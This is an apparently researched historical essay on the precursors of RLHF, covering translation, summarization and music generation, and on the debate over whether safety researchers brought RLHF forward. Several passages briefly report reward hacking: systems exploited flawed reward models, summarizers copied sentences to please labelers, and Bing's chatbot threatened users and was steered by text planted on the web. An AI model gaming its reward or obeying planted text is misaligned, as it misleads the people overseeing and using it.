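eBay used machine translation to show product titles to Spanish-speaking customers, who could hover over a title, see the English original and give the translation one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to learn from about 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles.

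Customers' star ratings of translated product titles were nearly worthless as a measure of translation quality. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). One title, for a packet of bean seeds, got one star from customers and 4.66 from the experts. Other experts checked 2,000 customer ratings and agreed with 42% of them. Customers may have been rating the product, the photograph or their experience of buying it. But the experts also agreed poorly with one another, because many titles are strings of keywords and it is hard to say what a good translation of them would be.

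The first line of the following table is a system that had never seen product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues adapted it in several ways:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 |
| Learning directly from the star ratings | 28.19 |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Imitating eBay's existing translations, all of them | 34.47 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
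| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Real ratings did no better than shuffled ones. The large gains in the lower half came from exposure to product titles, and choosing the titles with the best ratings made no significant difference.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the ratings and used its predictions for translations that no customer had seen. This reward model was poor, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with real ratings, compared with 0.19 for MILABOT's. When the translation system trained on it, the predicted rating rose by 1.49 points while BLEU stayed at 28.41. An error measure that counts the edits needed to correct a translation worsened from 57.6 to 64.3. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults, and concluded that nobody should optimize for it directly.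 The drift penalty in RLHF is meant to limit this kind of failure.

Customers' searches and clicks were more useful for training than their opinions of the translations. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found products and translated the titles back. If a customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that called the lock a "cerradura", the translation had missed one of the customer's two words. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the system on about 164,000 searches, rewarding it for using words from the query. Imitating eBay's old translations raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 63%. Adding the feedback raised it to 68% but improved BLEU very little. They had to mix ordinary training into the reinforcement learning because the system would otherwise have learned to write titles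 that consisted only of the customer's search words.

### Eight hundred translations

A month later, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) took the opposite approach in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, carefully collecting a small number of ratings. University students who knew German and English judged 800 English translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better one in each.

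Ratings and pairwise comparisons were about equally reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Researchers can correct for a student who never gives more than a 3 by measuring each rating against that student's own average, which raised agreement to 0.28. No such correction exists for a choice between two options. Students agreed with their own earlier answers more often on comparisons, but the difference was not significant.

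The researchers then built a reward model for each kind of judgment. They trained the network for ratings to predict the average score, and used the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs. Since 800 translations are far too few for a neural network, four fifths of the training examples came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. The last step was RL against each reward model, starting from a general translation system:

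| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| General system | 27.0 |
| Learning directly from the students' ratings | 27.5 |
| RL on the reward model for pairs | 27.8 |
| RL on the reward model for ratings | 28.1 |
| RL with an unlimited supply of automatic scores | 32.5 |

The reward model roughly doubled the gain from the same ratings, because it could score new translations, while direct learning could only reuse the 800 old ones. This is good evidence for the second of the four claims, that people who used human judgments on text would have come to combine a reward model with RL. However, the gains were small, and Kreutzer and colleagues measured them with BLEU, the score that had misled Google, rather than asking people whether the final translations were better.

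Ratings worked better than pairwise choices here, contrary to the usual assumption in preference-based RL. The comparison was slightly unfair to pairwise choices, since 400 choices carry less information than 800 scores. The question was still open two years later, when *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized others for promoting learning from pairwise preferences, for summaries and for language models, without evaluating how reliable the preferences were.

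### From robots to summaries

Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Wirth had developed preference-based RL. Their reason for using it was the price of the alternative, which was to train on summaries that people had written. As a sign of the expense, they cited a report that even a simple evaluation of summaries for one research competition had taken 3,000 hours of human work. Their method is called APRIL, like the one by Akrour's team, and it builds a summary of about ten news articles by picking sentences from them:

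1. The program shows the user two possible summaries and asks which is better. It picks summaries whose quality it is least certain of.
2. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The model scores a summary by a weighted sum of 200 numbers that record which pairs of neighboring words the summary contains.
3. It ranks possible summaries by combining this score with a hand-written rule, which favors summaries that cover the articles without repeating themselves.
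4. An RL algorithm practices building summaries, 5,000 times over. The reward is the share of possible summaries that rank lower, so a summary that ranks above 93% of them earns 0.93.

The user takes part only in step 1, and a few answers then provide as many rewards as the RL needs. Sokolov's method, by contrast, asked the user a new question for every adjustment.

Gao and colleagues simulated the users' answers with ROUGE, and made some of the simulated users unreliable. On the 2004 competition data, the hand-written rule gave a ROUGE score of 37.2. Ten answers from a perfectly consistent user raised it to 41.0, and a hundred raised it to 41.5. Sokolov's method reached 39.2 after a hundred answers. With a very inconsistent user, ten answers raised it only to 38.8. After ten answers the hand-written rule had 70% of the weight, and when the rule was left out, no method of choosing questions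 produced a better ranking than the rule alone.

Seven people then compared summaries by the two methods on three topics, and all of them preferred APRIL's every time. But APRIL had learned from a simulated user, so people only judged the summaries and did not train the system. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, added experiments with real users and reported that the users could easily give reliable preferences between summaries.

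APRIL started learning from scratch for each user and each set of articles. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a single reward model to judge summaries of any news article. Researchers outside the group had already paid crowd workers to rate 2,500 summaries of 500 articles, with five workers rating each summary. Böhm and colleagues first used these ratings to check ROUGE and found that more than half of the summaries ROUGE scored as good were not rated good by the workers.

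They built the reward model on BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT converted the article and summary into numbers, from which a small network computed a score. They tried training the network to predict the ratings themselves, and also to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each article had five summaries and therefore ten pairs. Training on pairs worked slightly better. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE and about 0.31 to 0.40 for the models without BERT. A model already trained on a great deal of text evidently needs fewer human judgments to learn what a good summary looks like, and general language models were improving quickly at the time.

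The clearest test of the reward model used a system with two parts, one that selects sentences and one that rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues trained the selecting part with RL, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with their learned reward, keeping everything else the same. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. Summaries averaged 1.75 with ROUGE and 2.20 with the learned reward, which produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles. The system trained with the learned reward had a lower ROUGE score. A second system, which only selects sentences, also got higher ratings than two leading competitors, but it differed from them in more than its reward.

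The tests were small, but a reward learned from people's ratings led to text that other people preferred, which Google had not achieved with BLEU. The RL affected only the choice of sentences. The part that wrote new sentences was trained on human summaries by supervised learning, and it sometimes got facts wrong. In one summary, it attributed a boxer's promise to his opponent.

Böhm and colleagues suggested that the same idea could improve translation, sentence simplification and dialogue. They posted their paper in September 2019, the same year OpenAI published its first experiments with human preferences and language models. OpenAI's work on summaries followed in 2020.

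### A penalty for forgetting how to write

All these systems began with supervised training on human text, and RL can destroy what they learned from it. The eBay team prevented this by mixing supervised training into RL. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler kept their system from trying unusual translations, since the reward model could not have scored them reliably. A more general solution came from outside translation, before Christiano's paper.

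In November 2016 Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, described a method for improving a network that composes melodies. The network had learned to predict the next note and produced tunes that wandered and repeated themselves. Rules from music theory could serve as rewards, but nobody can capture beauty in a set of rules, and RL on the rules alone would discard everything the network knew about real music. Earlier researchers had used ordinary training only as a starting point for RL, which then overwrote it. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximize

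average reward / c − (distance from the original network)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Multiplying everything by c gives the formula for RLHF, with c in the place of β.

For each note, the penalty adds two terms to the reward. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the original network gave the note, which discourages notes that would sound strange in real music. With this term alone, the network would play the single best note every time. The second is minus the logarithm of the probability that the new network gives the note, which rewards the network for spreading probability across several notes.

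For a choice of one note, the best policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / c)

Suppose the original network plays note A 90% of the time and note B 10%, and the rules give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. With c = 1, B's share becomes (0.1 × 2.72) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72), or 23%. With c = 0.25, it becomes 86%. Without the penalty, the network would play B every time. The reward shifts probability among notes that the original network might play, but a note it would never play stays at zero whatever its reward.

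The penalty measures distance from a fixed starting point, whereas Wirth's 2016 method and Christiano's robot experiments limit the change at each step. Penalizing that distance makes sense only if the starting point is worth staying near, as it is for a network that has learned from human music or writing.

Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the old ones. People had no other role in the work, which also generated molecules that might serve as drugs. Jaques and colleagues justified the penalty by arguing that a system should not rely completely on either a hand-made reward, which nobody can fully trust, or the data, which have their own flaws. This reasoning applies equally to human feedback.

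Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their chatbot wrote its own replies, choosing each word from about 20,000. It learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations with people, and the researchers worked out the rewards afterwards from signs in the conversations of what people had liked. Unlike in MILABOT, human reactions changed how the program wrote. The researchers then had people talk to the trained chatbots, and reported significant improvements over earlier methods of learning from recorded data.

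In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi and colleagues (2019) trained models to judge conversations and used the models' judgments to improve a system that generates spoken replies. They tried two methods, and people preferred the replies from both to the original system's.

The penalty, one of the five ingredients of RLHF, came from work on generating better melodies. Developers of RLHF for language models adopted it, and it is still in use. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), which is about fine-tuning language models without making them forget, cites both papers by Jaques's teams.

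### Testing independence by citation

Any work on text that appeared after June 2017 may owe something to Christiano and colleagues. The simplest check is whether it cites them:

| Work | Date | Stated motive | Judgments used in training | Cites Christiano's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | November 2016 | Correct a generator's faults without losing what it learned | None | Came earlier |
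| Nguyen and colleagues | July 2017 | Ratings cost less than translations | Simulated | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (eBay) | April 2018 | Use a company's plentiful customer feedback | Real | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (TED talks) | May 2018 | Find out which feedback is reliable enough to learn from | Real | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | August 2018 | Human summaries are expensive | Simulated | Yes |
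| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | ROUGE is a misleading reward | Real | No |

None of the stated motives concerns the safety of advanced AI. They are about cost, or about scores that fail to measure quality.

A missing citation is weak evidence of independence, as two of these papers illustrate. Kreutzer and Riezler worked on both 2018 translation studies, which came out about a month apart, but only the second cites Christiano. They had probably read his paper by the time they finished the first. Böhm's paper does not cite Christiano either, but Gao worked on it, and it cites Gao's and Kreutzer's 2018 papers, which do.

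A citation does not prove influence either, so it helps to look at what each group borrowed. Gao and colleagues mention Christiano's Atari experiments as one example of preference-based RL, alongside Wirth's work with robots. They took their problem from Sokolov and their approach from the Darmstadt tradition, and thanked Fürnkranz and Wirth for comments. Their method would probably have been the same without Christiano's paper. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler did follow Christiano in applying the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs. But the formula was 66 years old, Sokolov and Riezler had worked on pairwise feedback before 2017, and the reward model that performed best in the experiments by Kreutzer and colleagues learned from ratings, without the formula.

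The eBay reward model came from another line of research, the study of clicks. Kreutzer's team adapted a technique for estimating the reward of options nobody had tried. John Langford, who had worked on Yahoo's news recommendations, and two colleagues had developed it for contextual bandits in 2011. Its use for text did not depend on OpenAI and DeepMind's work training a robot to do backflips.

Nguyen's paper appeared a month after Christiano's, so its experiments are very unlikely to have been a response to it. It cites earlier work on learning from people, including Cobot, Pilarski's prosthetic arm, and Thomaz and Breazeal's study of how people give rewards. These older traditions had reached text generation by the middle of 2017, and Nguyen's team knew the idea came from them.

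The 2019 papers are harder to judge. Christiano's method was by then two years old and well known among RL researchers, so neither the dialogue papers nor Böhm's could establish independence from it, whatever they cited. They do indicate how far groups outside the safety community had got by the time OpenAI applied human preferences to language models. Böhm's group had built a reward model on a pretrained language model and trained a summarizer against it with RL, and human raters preferred the results. The group relied on 2,500 rated summaries from another project, and used BERT to judge summaries but not to write them.

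## What the cases share and where they differ

In September 2019, the month Böhm's group posted its summarizer, OpenAI published a system with all five ingredients of RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. The table compares earlier systems with this one. A case counts as having judgments at scale if real people gave at least 5,000, the number of comparisons Ziegler's team needed for its simplest tasks.

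| Case | Who judged | Writes fluent text | Judgments at scale | Reward model | RL trained on | Limit on drift | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE, 1997 | Callers | No | No | Yes | No RL | No | Compare telephone services |
| Cobot, 2000 | Chat users | No | No | No | Users' rewards | No | Make remarks users like |
| NJFun, 2002 | A program | No | No | No | Task success | No | Settle design questions with data |
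| RankNet, 2005 | Paid judges | No | Yes | Yes | No RL | No | Better web search |
| TAMER, 2008 | Trainers | No | No | Yes | No RL | No | Let non-programmers teach machines |
| CueFlik, 2008 | One user | No | No | Yes | No RL | No | Let users make their own search rules |
| LinUCB at Yahoo, 2010 | Readers, by clicking | No | Yes | Predicts clicks | Clicks, one step | No | More clicks |
| APRIL for robots, 2012 | A program | No | No | Yes | No RL | No | Train robots whose goal nobody can write down |
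| Chess annotations, 2012 | Chess experts | No | Yes | Yes | No RL | No | Use judgments that already existed |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | A program | No | No | Yes | Reward model | Per update | Avoid hand-tuned rewards |
| Su's restaurant service, 2016 | Callers | No | No | Yes | Reward model | No | Learn from callers cheaply |
| Li and Monroe's chatbot, 2016 | Nobody | Chat replies | No | No | Hand-written reward | Partly | Livelier conversation |
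| Sequence Tutor, 2016 | Nobody | Melodies | No | No | Music rules | Yes | Correct a generator's faults |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Reward model | Per update, for robots | Safety, and tasks without a reward |
| Nguyen's translator, 2017 | A program | Translations | No | No | Simulated ratings | No | Ratings cost less than translations |
| MILABOT, 2017 | Crowd workers and users | Picks replies | Yes | Yes | Reward model and user scores | No | Advance AI research |
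| Kreutzer's TED translator, 2018 | Students | Translations | Yes | Yes | Reward model | Partly | Find out which feedback is reliable |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Paid labelers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward model | Yes | Make RL practical and safe for real tasks |

By the end of 2016, every ingredient existed somewhere, but the text generators worked only on narrow tasks. Only the two rows with OpenAI researchers list safety as a motive.

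The table gives only one date for each line of work. Knox and Stone had already put predicted approval into an RL algorithm's reward in 2010. Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey also lists Akrour's 2014 method among those that ran RL on a learned reward.

### Findings that recur

Several groups chose comparisons over scores because they thought people found comparisons easier. Much of the support for this comes from the researchers' own experience. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and Christiano's team had found the same with robots. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler measured consistency and found that their students were about as consistent with five-point ratings as with comparisons.

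Comparisons can also be easy to give but unreliable. Ziegler's labelers picked the best of four texts, so they could make several judgments after reading each prompt once. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of these choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of choices about which text was most positive and 46% of choices between summaries.

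Feedback that people volunteer is sparse, and its meaning varies. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Robert Loftin and colleagues, in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mainly punished mistakes. Silence suggests a mistake if it comes from the first kind of trainer and approval if it comes from the second. Loftin's team found that experience training pets could affect which strategy a person used. Asking for a comparison removes this ambiguity because the person has to answer, but people's standards can still change.

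Systems that optimize a fixed proxy for human judgment tend to exploit its errors. YouTube's recommendations did this with clicks, and Christiano's Pong players did it with a reward model. Ziegler's team compared two summarizers, one whose reward model kept receiving new human judgments and one whose reward model learned only from judgments of the original model's text. Labelers preferred the first 71% of the time.

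New judgments can correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar text, but not a mistake that the raters keep making. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers that learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones people had written, though not to summaries made by copying the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a system on the labelers who trained it shows only that it has learned to satisfy them.

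The best-supported finding is that a learned model of human judgment saves people's time. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of what their agents did. Each of Ziegler's RL runs used 2 million generated texts. At five seconds each, the slow end of the range for Christiano's contractors, rating all of those texts would take about 2,800 hours, while 5,000 comparisons would take about seven hours.

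### How the systems differed

Most gaps in the table follow from what each system produced. Rankers such as RankNet and selectors such as MILABOT had few enough options to score them all, so they could work without RL and didn't need a limit on drift. Robots and game players often needed RL, but Christiano's started with no skills that a limit on drift would have protected. Text and music generators had the most use for both RL and a limit on drift, and before 2017 the researchers who trained them with RL mostly used automatic scores or hand-written rewards.

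The amount and meaning of the feedback depended on who gave it. A single trainer, as in CueFlik, could teach a system their own taste without having to agree with anyone. Yahoo's readers supplied millions of reactions without knowing it, but a click could mean many things. Paid raters cost money, but researchers could direct their judgments. Ziegler's team sent its labeling contractor, Scale AI, written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

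The systems also differed in how they accounted for the later effects of an action. In TAMER the human trainer did this, in NJFun the algorithm did, and Yahoo's program did not need to. Ziegler's labelers judged finished texts, so they could see how each one turned out, and the RL algorithm only had to work out which words had led to the score. Unlike NJFun and MILABOT, this setup did not account for what a reader might say next.

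### People and methods that crossed between fields

Peter Stone is the clearest personal link between the cases. He worked on Cobot at AT&T Labs and later moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where Bradley Knox wrote his doctoral thesis on learning from human reward. Christiano's team cited that thesis. Stone also co-wrote *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019), a review that covers Cobot, TAMER and Christiano's experiments. Satinder Singh, who worked on both Cobot and NJFun, later studied how a system could learn its own reward function, and the 2017 survey of preference-based RL cites that research.

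Search ranking methods reached robotics through Thorsten Joachims. Akrour's group used his RankSVM, as did researchers who trained programs to play chess and Othello. He also co-authored Jain's work on robot arms, which borrowed the measure nDCG from search. An expert scored 2,100 movements, and Jain's team used nDCG to check how well the program ranked them. After 20 rounds of feedback, nDCG for the top-ranked movement averaged between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the type of task.

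Recommendation systems influenced robotics too. Akrour and colleagues took their rule for choosing the next question from research on online recommendation, in which a program shows a user several options and learns from which one they choose. They also drew on a tool by Eric Brochu and colleagues that had people rank images to find a visual effect they liked. Christiano's team cited a later paper by Brochu on designing animations.

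Darmstadt connected preference-based RL to research on language. Akrour moved there from Paris, and Gurevych and Meyer, who worked on summaries, wrote a paper with Fürnkranz in 2018. The 2017 survey thanks the translation researcher Stefan Riezler for discussions that "greatly influenced this paper".

Christiano's team thanked the dialogue researchers Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts of the 2017 paper, and cited an article the two had written with Layla El Asri about learning a reward from scores. Three of the team's six members, Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, later worked on Ziegler's experiments. Ziegler's team took its use of comparisons from the 2017 paper and its drift penalty from Jaques, and cited the translation and summarization work of Nguyen, Kreutzer and Gao.

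The neural side of search ranking is largely missing from this network. In a table of the formulas used to train preference-based methods, Wirth and colleagues cited Christiano's paper for the formula RankNet had used 12 years earlier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes training language models on preferences as a convergence of two bodies of work, RL for language models and general methods for learning from human preferences. Neither description mentions search.

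Researchers are still connecting the study of clicks to preference-based RL. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) presents a search or recommendation page as a natural example of preference-based RL, in which the user chooses between two options and the pair shown can affect what the user does next.

### Why nobody had combined all five by 2017

The main obstacle was that nobody had a general text generator good enough to train this way. Pretraining on a great deal of ordinary text solved this. Ziegler's team used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2019, as the policy and as the basis of the reward model. Pretraining improved three of the five ingredients: the policy, the reward model, and the drift penalty. The penalty benefited because it kept the policy close to a model that already wrote well.

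Lambert similarly writes that, in current practice, RLHF needs a strong model to begin with. Li and Monroe's chatbot needed a special reward to avoid dull exchanges, which shows how weak the alternatives were in 2016.

Pretraining also reduces the number of judgments a reward model needs, as Böhm's results suggested. Labelers judged Ziegler's style models about as good when trained on 5,000 comparisons as on 20,000. The team suggested that style needed little data because pretrained networks can learn to recognize positive and negative text from very few examples, as earlier research had shown. Summarization still took 60,000 comparisons.

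The second obstacle was the cost of human judgments, which Sokolov and Nguyen avoided by simulating the judges. Wirth and colleagues reported that leading methods needed only 5 to 40 preferences on standard test problems, and warned that human labor was expensive.

Chess was an exception because experts had already annotated large databases of games. Wirth and Fürnkranz derived 2.12 million preferences from such annotations and learned a scoring function that used only 15 features of a position and came close to a hand-made one. Nobody had a comparable list of features for good writing, so without pretraining a network would have had to learn them from the judgments.

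The RL algorithms were also recent. Christiano's team trained its robots with a method from 2015, and Ziegler's team used proximal policy optimization, which dates from 2017.

These obstacles explain the delay for general chatbots better than for translation, where Google had most of what it needed by 2016. Even for translation, a reward model would have been hard to build from a modest number of ratings, as experiments with TED talks showed in 2018.

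## The dispute over whether it would have happened anyway

ChatGPT's release set off a rush of investment in AI, and some people who feared advanced AI blamed RLHF for the rush. About two months after the release, Paul Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. If other developers would have built the method anyway, the safety-motivated researchers bore less responsibility. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, disputed this defense in the comments, and others have continued the argument since.

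### What Christiano remembers

Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He argued that the method becomes more useful as models get stronger, so more people have a reason to build it. He also argued that safety researchers probably caused only a small share of the progress in AI, because they are a small share of the people working on it and were not trying to speed it up. He had talked to many people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF, and never thought it plausible that nobody would apply RL to language models.

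Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training on good answers written by people worked nearly as well. This counts against the idea that RLHF was inevitable, since companies with a good substitute had less need for it. He accepted that without RLHF, cruder methods would most likely have served the same purpose. His argument therefore supports the first of the four claims, that developers would have used human judgments somehow, more strongly than the other three.

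Another of his recollections supports the opposite side. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and so did many safety researchers. The RL cases support this, since researchers tried to manage with a few dozen comparisons or used a program as the judge. The reviewers who called the 2017 paper incremental do not contradict him, because a method can be obvious and still look too expensive. But the belief was not universal, since search companies were already paying for human judgments on a large scale.

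Even OpenAI could not have developed RLHF for language models much faster. In mid-2017 Christiano built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, who later developed GPT. Language models were then too weak for the results to justify scaling it up. Christiano had hoped to finish a working version in the first half of 2018, but the team's first project on language models took until 2019.

### Causing an event and moving its date

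Habryka complained that some researchers had defended their work on RLHF in two incompatible ways, saying that it was valuable because it might not otherwise have happened and that it did no harm because it would have happened anyway. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF, Christiano's work had no net effect. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters a great deal, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect this way.

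How much it matters depends on what else has to be ready. Suppose that a popular chatbot needs both a strong language model and a method for tuning it to human judgments. Then

chatbot date = the later of the model date and the method date

The dates in this table are invented:

| Who develops the method | Method ready | Model ready | Chatbot appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-motivated researchers | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
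| Others, working quickly | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Others, working slowly | 2024 | 2022 | 2024 |

In the first row, the safety-motivated researchers caused the chatbot in the everyday sense, because it used their work. If others would have worked quickly, the researchers made the method arrive a year sooner but did not make the chatbot arrive any sooner. If others would have worked slowly, they made the method arrive four years sooner and the chatbot two years sooner.

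Christiano's two positions are compatible if the world resembled the second row. He wrote that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. In that case, safety researchers would have gained extra years to study the method, while products would have arrived about when they would have anyway. If the world resembled the third row, the same work also brought the products forward, and he cannot claim credit for the extra years of study without also accounting for the earlier products.

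An event can also be certain to happen and still be long delayed. Suppose that without the safety-motivated researchers there was a 50% chance that RLHF would have become standard six months later, a 35% chance of two years, a 10% chance of five years and a 5% chance of 20 years. It always happens in the end, and half the time the delay is short. But the average delay is

0.50 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.45 years

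A 5% chance of a 20-year delay adds one year to the average delay. Two people who agree on the most likely course of events can therefore disagree widely about the average if one of them thinks long delays are more likely than the other does.

### The missing pipelines

Habryka's best evidence is his claim that, when ChatGPT came out, no lab focused on making AI more capable had built an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic. He set Anthropic aside because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. He counted a year and a half since GPT-3, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the other labs had had almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

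DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and published it about two months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, who led the project, had come from OpenAI, where in 2018 he started the larger team that produced the first RLHF results on language models. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at both companies, wrote a critical history called *What just happened?* (2026), in which he quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying he had thought Sparrow's method would not work because "just using RL seemed too easy". Sparrow is therefore better evidence that researchers bring methods with them when they change companies than that companies develop the same methods independently.

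The academic studies do not refute Habryka's argument either. In a pipeline, a company continually collects judgments, retrains its reward model on them and updates a system that customers use. Kreutzer's translator, by contrast, learned from a single batch of 800 translations, and Böhm's summarizer used ratings that another project had collected. The studies do support the second claim, because they show that people outside the safety community combined reward models with RL on text. Habryka's argument is about companies and dates, so it bears on the third and fourth claims.

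Google is the hardest case to explain for those who think RLHF was inevitable. By 2016 it had a neural translator, a working RL method and human raters, but on Habryka's account it still had no RLHF pipeline for language models six years later. Its inaction after 2019 is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI was publishing its results, and a company that can read about a competitor's method may reasonably wait to see whether it succeeds. Without OpenAI's papers, Google would have had less to copy but also less reason to wait.

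### Whether a simpler method would have been enough

Christiano compared two OpenAI models that followed GPT-3. The company had tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised training and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them on similar tasks. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it on good dialogues without RL would have had a very similar effect.

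Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI already sold developers access to a model that followed instructions, but it had not become popular in the same way. He called supervised instruction tuning an obvious commercial step and noted that several other groups had developed it around the same time as InstructGPT.

Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, especially over what a chatbot must not say, and that the lack of such control had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He saw a test of this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users after its release in February 2023. One writer had guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot with much less commercial value than ChatGPT.

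The Bing episode is weak evidence because the account of its training was a guess. Another commenter noted that the chatbot often repeated itself, and that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA had shown this fault, although their developers had trained both without RLHF. Microsoft may simply have done the supervised training badly. The chatbot also searched the web, and users planted text there to steer it.

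Ngo sides with Habryka and cites OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He says the larger model had received supervised tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with GPT-3 before any tuning. The result therefore shows the value of tuning on human data in general, but gives little evidence of how much RL improved the answers. Ngo also passes on a warning from the researcher Beth Barnes that the result probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because the model was trained on the labelers' preferences.

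The older cases are a better test of the commercial argument because they show what companies did when they had human judgments and a product to improve. Microsoft and YouTube used models of people's judgments to rank pages and videos, and eBay gained more from imitating its old translations than from RL. Each company learned from people by whatever method suited the product. The groups that ran RL on a learned reward before 2019 were mostly in universities or at OpenAI and DeepMind, and were often studying RL itself.

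A commercial motive is enough reason to expect a company to tune models on human judgments in some way, but not to expect RLHF unless the company also employs people who know RL and want to use it.

### John Schulman and the other candidates

Christiano named John Schulman of OpenAI as someone who would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without help from Christiano's own group, because Schulman specialized in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning and had developed proximal policy optimization, the RL algorithm that Ziegler's team used. His team built ChatGPT.

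Habryka did not accept the example, because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this and thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Ngo's recollections support both descriptions. Schulman worked mainly on RL but had co-written the 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and Christiano. In 2021 he was leading work on WebGPT, a model that looked things up online. Ngo calls it the direct predecessor of ChatGPT and remembers Schulman presenting it partly as safety research, arguing that a model able to check facts would be more honest. That argument persuaded several safety-motivated researchers to join the project.

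Which of Schulman's contributions depended on a concern for safety, his own or other people's, is a better guide to what he would have done anyway than which group he belonged to. His expertise in RL apparently did not depend on it. But ChatGPT also drew on techniques from InstructGPT, which grew out of work led by Irving and Christiano. Without that work, Schulman would have had GPT-3 and the academic papers on translation and summarization, and would have had to build the rest. Irving's larger team started in 2018, had its first results in 2019, and built much of the necessary infrastructure on the way. A delay of a year or two is a reasonable guess for someone as capable as Schulman, and ten years is hard to believe.

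Ngo expects that the team that launched ChatGPT reasoned that someone else would release such a product if OpenAI did not. But he writes that the main candidates were also researchers nominally motivated by safety, who justified their own work in the same way. He calls this a colossal failure of coordination.

Applying this argument to RLHF means asking what would have happened without a whole community instead of without one team. Suppose that OpenAI's team would finish a product-ready method in 2022, Anthropic's in 2023, DeepMind's in 2024, and the first team with no safety motive in 2026. Removing only OpenAI's team delays the method by a year, and removing only one of the other two causes no delay, because OpenAI's team still finishes first. Removing all three delays it by four years. Each team could therefore have truthfully said that its own absence would make little difference, even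 though the community as a whole brought the method forward by four years.

The argument is persuasive about the leading labs, but it does not extend to the university groups in translation, summarization and dialogue, which were working towards RLHF for other reasons. However, those groups lacked a model like GPT-3, which only a rich company could train.

### Who would have built the language models

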